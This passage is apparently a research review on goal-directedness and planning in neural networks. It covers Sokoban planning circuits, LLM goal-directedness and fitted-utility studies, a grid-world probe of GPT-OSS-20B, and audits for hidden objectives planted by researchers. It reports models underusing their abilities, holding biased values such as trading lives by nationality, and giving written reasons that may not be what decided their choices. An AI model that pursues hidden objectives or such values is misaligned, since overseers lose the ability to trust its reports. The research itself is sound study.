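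To check this, they erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. They also edited channels to make the network take a different action from the one it had chosen. For box movement, editing the channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time and using a probe worked 82.5 per cent of the time. For the player's movement, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. The probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

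The most successful edits, which worked 99.7 per cent of the time, were to channels that represent only the next action. This is weak evidence of planning, because those channels come just before the network's output, and even a network that acted purely by reflex would have similar ones. A high success rate shows that an activation affects behaviour, but it doesn't show what the activation represents.

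A plan starts as short segments next to the boxes and targets. The network extends these segments with kernels, small patterns of weights that it applies at every square. The kernel for "right" passes activation from one square to the next along a rightward path. Some kernels extend a path forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and the two segments can meet in the middle. Weaker kernels make a path turn, so a path usually goes straight until something blocks it. The kernels contain part of a world model because they encode which square each move leads to.

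Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a path from extending through the obstacle. The same kernels then carry the negative activation back along the path and erase its last few squares, which lets another path grow from an earlier turning point. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative activations at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated this test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly faded beside a negative activation. The change prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in channels for moves more than about ten steps ahead, and in 48.9 per cent in channels for nearer moves, where negative activations have other uses.

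If two routes for the same box remain, their channels inhibit each other at the square where the routes separate. Suppose the activation is 0.6 for "right" and 0.5 for "down", and each round adds half of the gap to the larger value and subtracts the same amount from the smaller. The values become 0.65 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.35, then 0.95 and 0.15, so a small lead quickly becomes a large one. The real network's arithmetic is more complicated but has the same effect. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

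This understanding also let them repair a failure. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on larger ones its plans faded before they reached the target. It could solve one zigzag level only up to 15 squares across. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 raised that limit to 25. Larger multipliers could leave the network unable to drop a bad plan.

### What makes one route win

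Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that a path's activation works somewhat like a value function, because it affects whether the network keeps that path. Targets give paths positive activation, obstacles give them negative activation, and the network keeps the path with the strongest activation. This is closer to a selection criterion than anything in the maze studies, because it concerns how the network chooses between plans.

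The resulting criterion differs from the training reward. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, which penalized longer routes, but the network's activations don't represent route length. The network still usually picks the shorter route because paths grow only a few squares at a time, so a short path usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses the others.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's starting activations, each with its last two squares missing. The network chose the longer route, which lowers the reward by about 0.6 if each extra square takes one step. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. So it seems to prefer whichever route connects first, with the strength of the activation deciding close cases.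 In ordinary levels, the shortest route is usually also the first to connect, much as the cheese and the corner coincided in the mouse's training. The test separated the two rules, but it used a single level and activations that the network might never produce by itself.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is a mesa-optimizer, which requires both a search and an explicit objective. The search is well supported. Whether the objective is explicit is less clear, since the preference for short routes comes from how fast paths grow and no activation represents it. The network also has a separate output that estimates future reward. They think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels, which would make it sensitive to length. Anyone who took that output as the criterion would therefore have wrongly predicted the choice of the shorter route.

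The competition between paths also doesn't explain why the network plans to push boxes onto targets. It does so partly because some of its weights start backward paths at every target. Researchers could try to make the network start these paths from an ordinary floor square instead. If it then pushed boxes to that square, and found a new route there when a wall blocked the first, the intervention would have changed the goal of its plans. Bush and colleagues changed a single route, which doesn't show whether the goal changed too.

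Research on chess networks has the same gap. Bush and colleagues cite 2024 work by Erik Jenner and others, who found evidence that a chess-playing network looks ahead but did not investigate whether it could plan more generally. Signs of a later move in the network's activations would be evidence of a plan, but finding the criterion would also require learning what makes the network prefer the position that move leads to.

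Even the Sokoban network is only partly understood. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when it switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the whole plan. They found the same main mechanisms in four more separately trained networks, but all of these had the same design, with channels laid out like the board, which makes plans unusually easy to see. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network of a different design and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man, though they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment.

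## Goals and plans in language models

A Sokoban network plays only one game, and researchers can map its plans onto the board, but a language model can be prompted to write a poem, stack blocks or find a route through a maze. The model may also have goals from training besides the one in its prompt. Researchers have therefore studied how fully models pursue the goals they are given, whether their choices reveal preferences that nobody asked for, and whether their activations contain plans.

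### Effort towards a given goal

A model that does a task badly may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these two explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

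$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Here $R$ is the score on the task, $\pi$ is the model's policy, $\pi_0$ is a policy that acts at random, and $\Pi_c$ is the set of all policies with the same relevant capabilities as the model. Suppose the task is to build a high tower. The random policy builds 15 cm on average, the model builds 16 cm, and the model's capabilities would allow 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is $(16-15)/(17-15) = 0.5$. A model with weak capabilities can still score 1 if it does as well as they allow.

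The tasks use three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent. A model that measured blocks of 8 and 8.5 cm once each would get them in the wrong order about a third of the time. If it measured each block 16 times, it would get them wrong about 4 per cent of the time.

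In another task, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third version, it also has to build the towers, one action in five goes wrong at random, and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt the task. The last version combines all of this with noisy measurement.

To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues test each skill separately. For the two-block tower, they ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. If the model builds lower towers than this simulated builder, it isn't fully using its ability to measure.

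Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 fell short in this way. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when it also had to decide which towers to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so the measure seems to reflect something about the models as well as the tasks. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

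Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" modestly improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it still performed far below what its skills allowed.

The measure assumes that models use their abilities more fully on the small tests than on the full task. If a model also underused its abilities when estimating a single block, the measure would underestimate its capabilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Training may have taught a model to finish quickly or keep its answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of those goals effectively. Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, accept that this approach could in theory account for differences in ability.

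### Preferences fitted to choices

Researchers can look for preferences that come from training by asking a model to choose between outcomes when the prompt gives it no reason to favour either. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which outcome they would prefer in pairs drawn from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position.

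They then fitted a model in which each outcome $x$ has an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For example, if two outcomes have average utilities 1 apart and each has a variance of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76 per cent of the time.

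The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Some of the values were disturbing. For instance, the utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

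However, a model can rank options consistently without valuing some more than others. Suppose a model has no preference about which country's people it saves, but always breaks ties in alphabetical order. Its choices will contain no cycles, and swapping the order of the options won't reveal that it has no preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that Mazeika and colleagues' main findings did not replicate when a model could also say that it was indifferent. In a separate test on opinion surveys, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of the full text often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

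Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ask whether models respond sensibly when an outcome gets better. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. For example, a model that prefers curing a thousand patients to some alternative should not switch to the alternative when the number rises to two thousand. A set of seven versions passes if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one.

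Without written reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed in 25.3 per cent of series, the middle version in 54.1 per cent and the full version in 41.3 per cent. With reasoning, the figures rose to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent. Coherence improved with reasoning but didn't rise steadily with model size. The test is strict because one small dip fails the whole series, but a model that never responds to the improvements still passes.

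### The same choice in a different setting

Mazeika and colleagues' utilities were fairly stable under rewording and translation. But a model in use is usually doing some larger task, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) finds that the task affects the utilities much more than rewording or translation does. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes and five models. They presented each choice either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

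The overall ranking was similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but finer comparisons were less stable. On average, 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was about 2.5 times as large in one setting as in another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings.

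Some of the ratios varied far more than this, but the change in the typical ratio is better evidence because the extreme cases are hard to interpret. Trhlik and colleagues give "no change" a utility of 0, so an outcome to which the model is nearly indifferent has a utility close to 0, and dividing by it can give almost any number.

To check whether settings matter more than wording, the researchers ran a related experiment in which Llama 3.3 70B compared countries. Changing the setting significantly affected the results in 37 per cent of comparisons, rewording the question in 10 per cent, and changing the randomness of the model's output in 5 per cent. They also argue that asking the bare question is itself a setting, because it produced results unlike those of most other settings. One therefore can't treat the answers to bare questions as the model's real preferences and the rest as distortions.

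The simplest explanation is that the model's criterion depends on context, as it does for the mouse that goes to the cheese if the cheese is near and to the corner otherwise. But a model writing a Reddit post may instead choose what it thinks a Reddit user would choose. Its own criterion, perhaps to write a convincing post, would then be the same in every setting, and only its beliefs about the audience would change. Trhlik and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct.

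### Whether the preferences affect the model's work

If fitted utilities are part of a model's selection criterion, they should affect more than its answers to questions about preferences. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities generalise, but the models were still only stating preferences.

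Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed a more demanding test. They first fitted utilities for seven models, which were highly consistent and correctly predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese. The researchers told each model in the prompt that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if its work was judged the best. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other models compared the results without knowing which version had produced them.

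Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt, to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice:

| First prompt | Second prompt | First wins |
|---|---|---|
| Success brings an outcome the model ranked high | Success brings an outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
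| Success pays for something harmful | Mentions no sponsor or outcome | 40.5% |

The models did not perform detectably better for outcomes they ranked high than for outcomes they ranked low, although they could clearly improve when urged to. This suggests they weren't working for the outcomes at all. The reasoning resembles that of the devaluation experiments on rats.

Zhou and Ackerman report that high-ranked outcomes didn't improve the models' work compared with either low-ranked outcomes or no outcome. The low-ranked outcomes were often good too, since many involved saving lives in a less favoured group, so that contrast may have been too small to matter. But this wouldn't explain why high-ranked outcomes did no better than no outcome. The models may instead not have believed in the sponsor. The result for harmful outcomes suggests they didn't ignore the sponsor completely, although training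 may have taught them to work reluctantly when the outcome is harmful.

The fitted utilities are therefore best understood as a summary of how a model answers a certain kind of question. They predict those answers well, but there is little evidence that the model uses them to decide how hard to work. They might still influence decisions that resemble the original questions, such as which of two patients to recommend for treatment.

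### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an experiment in which researchers gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a simple goal and then examined its internal representations. The model receives a complete grid as text, with one symbol for each square, and has to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. It reasons in writing and then chooses one move. The grids range in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from open rooms to mazes without loops.

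The model made more mistakes when the task was harder. About 97 per cent of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. All its moves were optimal in open rooms, but only 67 per cent were optimal in mazes without loops.

The researchers then changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, exchanging rows and columns, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the route it had to take and not to incidental features of the layout. But the comparison may miss a preference for one direction. If the goals were equally likely to lie in any direction, a model that favoured moving up would do better on some grids after a reflection and worse on others, with no change on average. Comparing grids where the goal was above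 the start with grids where it was below would test for this more directly.

A second set of tests introduced a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still collected the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. Fewer than 3 per cent of its moves were non-optimal, so unnecessary steps towards the key made up only about 2 per cent of all its moves.

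In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them contained a useless key. The model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent on the same grid without the key.

The researchers suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress, perhaps from text about games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always override this association. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests also collected useless keys, but it had learned to do so from reward in very similar mazes. GPT-OSS-20B had no training on this task in the experiment. A more ordinary explanation is that the prompt said the model needed a key to open a door, so the model may sometimes have treated the presence of a key as a hint that it would need one. One could distinguish these explanations by telling the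 model that the key is useless, or by giving the key an unfamiliar name and symbol.

### The model's map and plan

To find out what the model represents, the researchers trained probes on its activations just before and just after its written reasoning. One probe received the activations and the coordinates of a square, then predicted whether the square contained a wall, the goal, the model's own position or nothing. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right for 39 per cent of squares and a small neural network for 76 per cent. The probe usually found the goal and the model's position, but it also gave the same labels to neighbouring squares. Its best guess for either was, on average, less than two steps from the correct square, even on the largest grids.

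Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. It had to predict them all at once, so it couldn't use its guess about one move to work out the next. Larger versions of this probe didn't consistently do better than smaller ones, which suggests that the probe was reading moves from the model and not solving the maze itself. The best version gave these results:

| What the probes read correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
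|---|---|---|
| The contents of a square | 75% | 60% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | Lower |

Random guessing would get the next move right 25 per cent of the time and all five moves right 0.1 per cent of the time. So the model already has some information about where it will go before it starts to reason. After reasoning, its activations contain clearer information about the next move, but less about the map and the later part of the route. The researchers think reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing the surroundings to selecting an action.

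The evidence for a long plan is weaker than the comparison with random guessing suggests. Routes often continue in a straight line, so always guessing five moves in the same direction would be right more often than the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing. A fairer comparison would be with a probe given only the grid, like the one Bush and colleagues used for Sokoban.

The researchers also used the decoded map to test whether the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This could mean that many mistakes came from a wrong map rather than a failure to pursue the goal, but a wrong move can also be right on a wrong map by chance, particularly in open rooms, where two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. The figure was 88 per cent in fairly open grids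 and 37 per cent in mazes without loops. Overall, the decoded map explained about 82 per cent of the model's moves, compared with 87 per cent for the real grid.

The decoded map explained more moves than the real grid when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the goal and the model. They take this as a sign that the model plans under uncertainty. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct, regardless of what the model represents. The grid also stays in the prompt, where the model can refer back to it while reasoning, so an imprecise map in its activations at one moment may not be the map it uses.

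Interventions would be the best way to settle this, but the first attempts failed. The researchers took activations from a grid in which the goal or the model's position was different and copied them into the original run. Replacing a single layer's activations did not change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. The move changed only when they replaced every layer's activations at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its answer. Replacing everything the model computes about the grid is almost the same as giving it the other grid, so this result doesn't show how the model uses the information.

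In the maze and Sokoban networks, by contrast, editing a few channels could redirect the player. The corresponding information in GPT-OSS-20B may be spread across many layers, or the probes may have found information that the model doesn't use. Either way, the probes show the model's map and its likely route, but not why it prefers that route. The useless key is better evidence about the criterion, because it shows that something other than the goal in the prompt affects the model's choices.

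### Rhymes chosen in advance

Interventions on plans have worked better in poetry. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that a model had candidate rhyme words active before it wrote the line ending in one of them. When they altered these candidates, the model wrote a different line.

A model produces text one word at a time, so it could in principle write most of a line before choosing a rhyme, but often no rhyme would fit. For example, if the previous line ended in "light" and the new one began "She put her shoes back in the", there would be no natural rhyme. A model that had already chosen "night" could lead up to it from the first word. Changing the planned word should then also affect the words before it, whereas a model that chose its rhyme last would write the same line up to the final word, whichever rhyme it chose.

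This short plan has a clear target, but the selection criterion is whatever makes the model choose one candidate over another. Both "night" and "bright" rhyme with "light", so the model must choose between them by meaning, rhythm or how common each word is. To find out which, one could change the poem's subject while keeping the rhyme, and check whether the strongest candidate before the line begins also changes.

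### Objectives planted by researchers

A method for finding a model's objective is hard to judge when nobody knows what the objective is. One solution is to train a known objective into a model and see whether people who haven't been told about it can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this with several teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

If a team fails in such an audit, its methods were inadequate, at least for that model and with the access it had. Success is harder to interpret, because a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arose in training. One reason is that the people who plant an objective will probably choose one they can describe in a sentence, and the teams can search for objectives of that kind. The corner-seeking mouse may not have had such a definite objective.

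Planting an objective also usually takes a separate round of training. A team that has the model from before this round can compare the two versions and look for what changed. Suppose someone trains a cheese-seeking mouse for another hour to visit red tiles. The differences between the old mouse and the new one will mostly concern red tiles. If an objective developed gradually, along with the mouse's ability to navigate, there would be no two versions whose comparison isolates it in this way.

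If researchers give a model a hidden objective by training it on written descriptions of that objective, the model may be able to repeat them, and a team could find the objective by getting the model to talk about it. A model that acquired an objective because pursuing it happened to earn reward may be unable to describe it. The teams also know that there is a hidden objective to find. An ordinary model may not have a single hidden objective, and a team that expects one might mistake a few odd habits for it.

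Researchers could make planted objectives more realistic by creating conditions in which an objective can develop, instead of specifying it. Langosco and colleagues did something like this with the mouse: they chose where to put the cheese and let training determine what the mouse would pursue. The drawback is that nobody then knows for certain which objective the system learned.

### Written reasoning as evidence

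Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning affects their choices. Ajayi and colleagues found that the same models made more coherent choices when they reasoned first. In the grid world, a model's probability for its chosen move was close to 1 by the time it had finished reasoning, so the choice was in effect already made. The selection criterion may therefore be a property of the model and its reasoning together, and a test that allows only a one-word answer could miss it.

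A model's written reasoning helps us find out what it has noticed. In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then carried on without doing so and built a poor tower. We can tell from the text that the model had noticed the better strategy, but not why it didn't follow it. It may have had a preference for finishing quickly, or it may have been imitating how people write when they are in a hurry.

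A model's reasoning can also show what it fails to consider. When the grid-world researchers hid parts of the grid until the model came near them, GPT-OSS-20B often retraced its steps and moved towards known dead ends. Its reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step and hardly ever with its earlier moves. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a much stronger model, showed the same pattern. This supports poor planning as the explanation, since avoiding the goal on purpose would not have required losing track of earlier moves.

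The text is less reliable as evidence of what decided the choice. Trhlik and colleagues found that the style of reasoning changed with the setting as well as the result. Models settled on a winner about halfway through their reasoning when writing a news article, but waited until the last third with the bare question or the video script. The bare question also produced the most hedging. Some of what looks like careful weighing may therefore be a style that suits the task. Aditya and Gerson found with Kimi K2.5 that the reason a model gives most often need not be the one that matters most.

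Researchers can test a model's stated reason by changing the facts it refers to and checking whether the choice changes. If the stated reason for taking the left-hand route is that it was shorter, the model should switch when the right-hand route becomes shorter. Researchers can also edit the written reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the choice stays the same after the sentence about distance is replaced with its opposite, that sentence probably didn't determine the choice. If the choice changes, the sentence affected it in that run, though the written reasoning may omit a further reason for choosing by distance.
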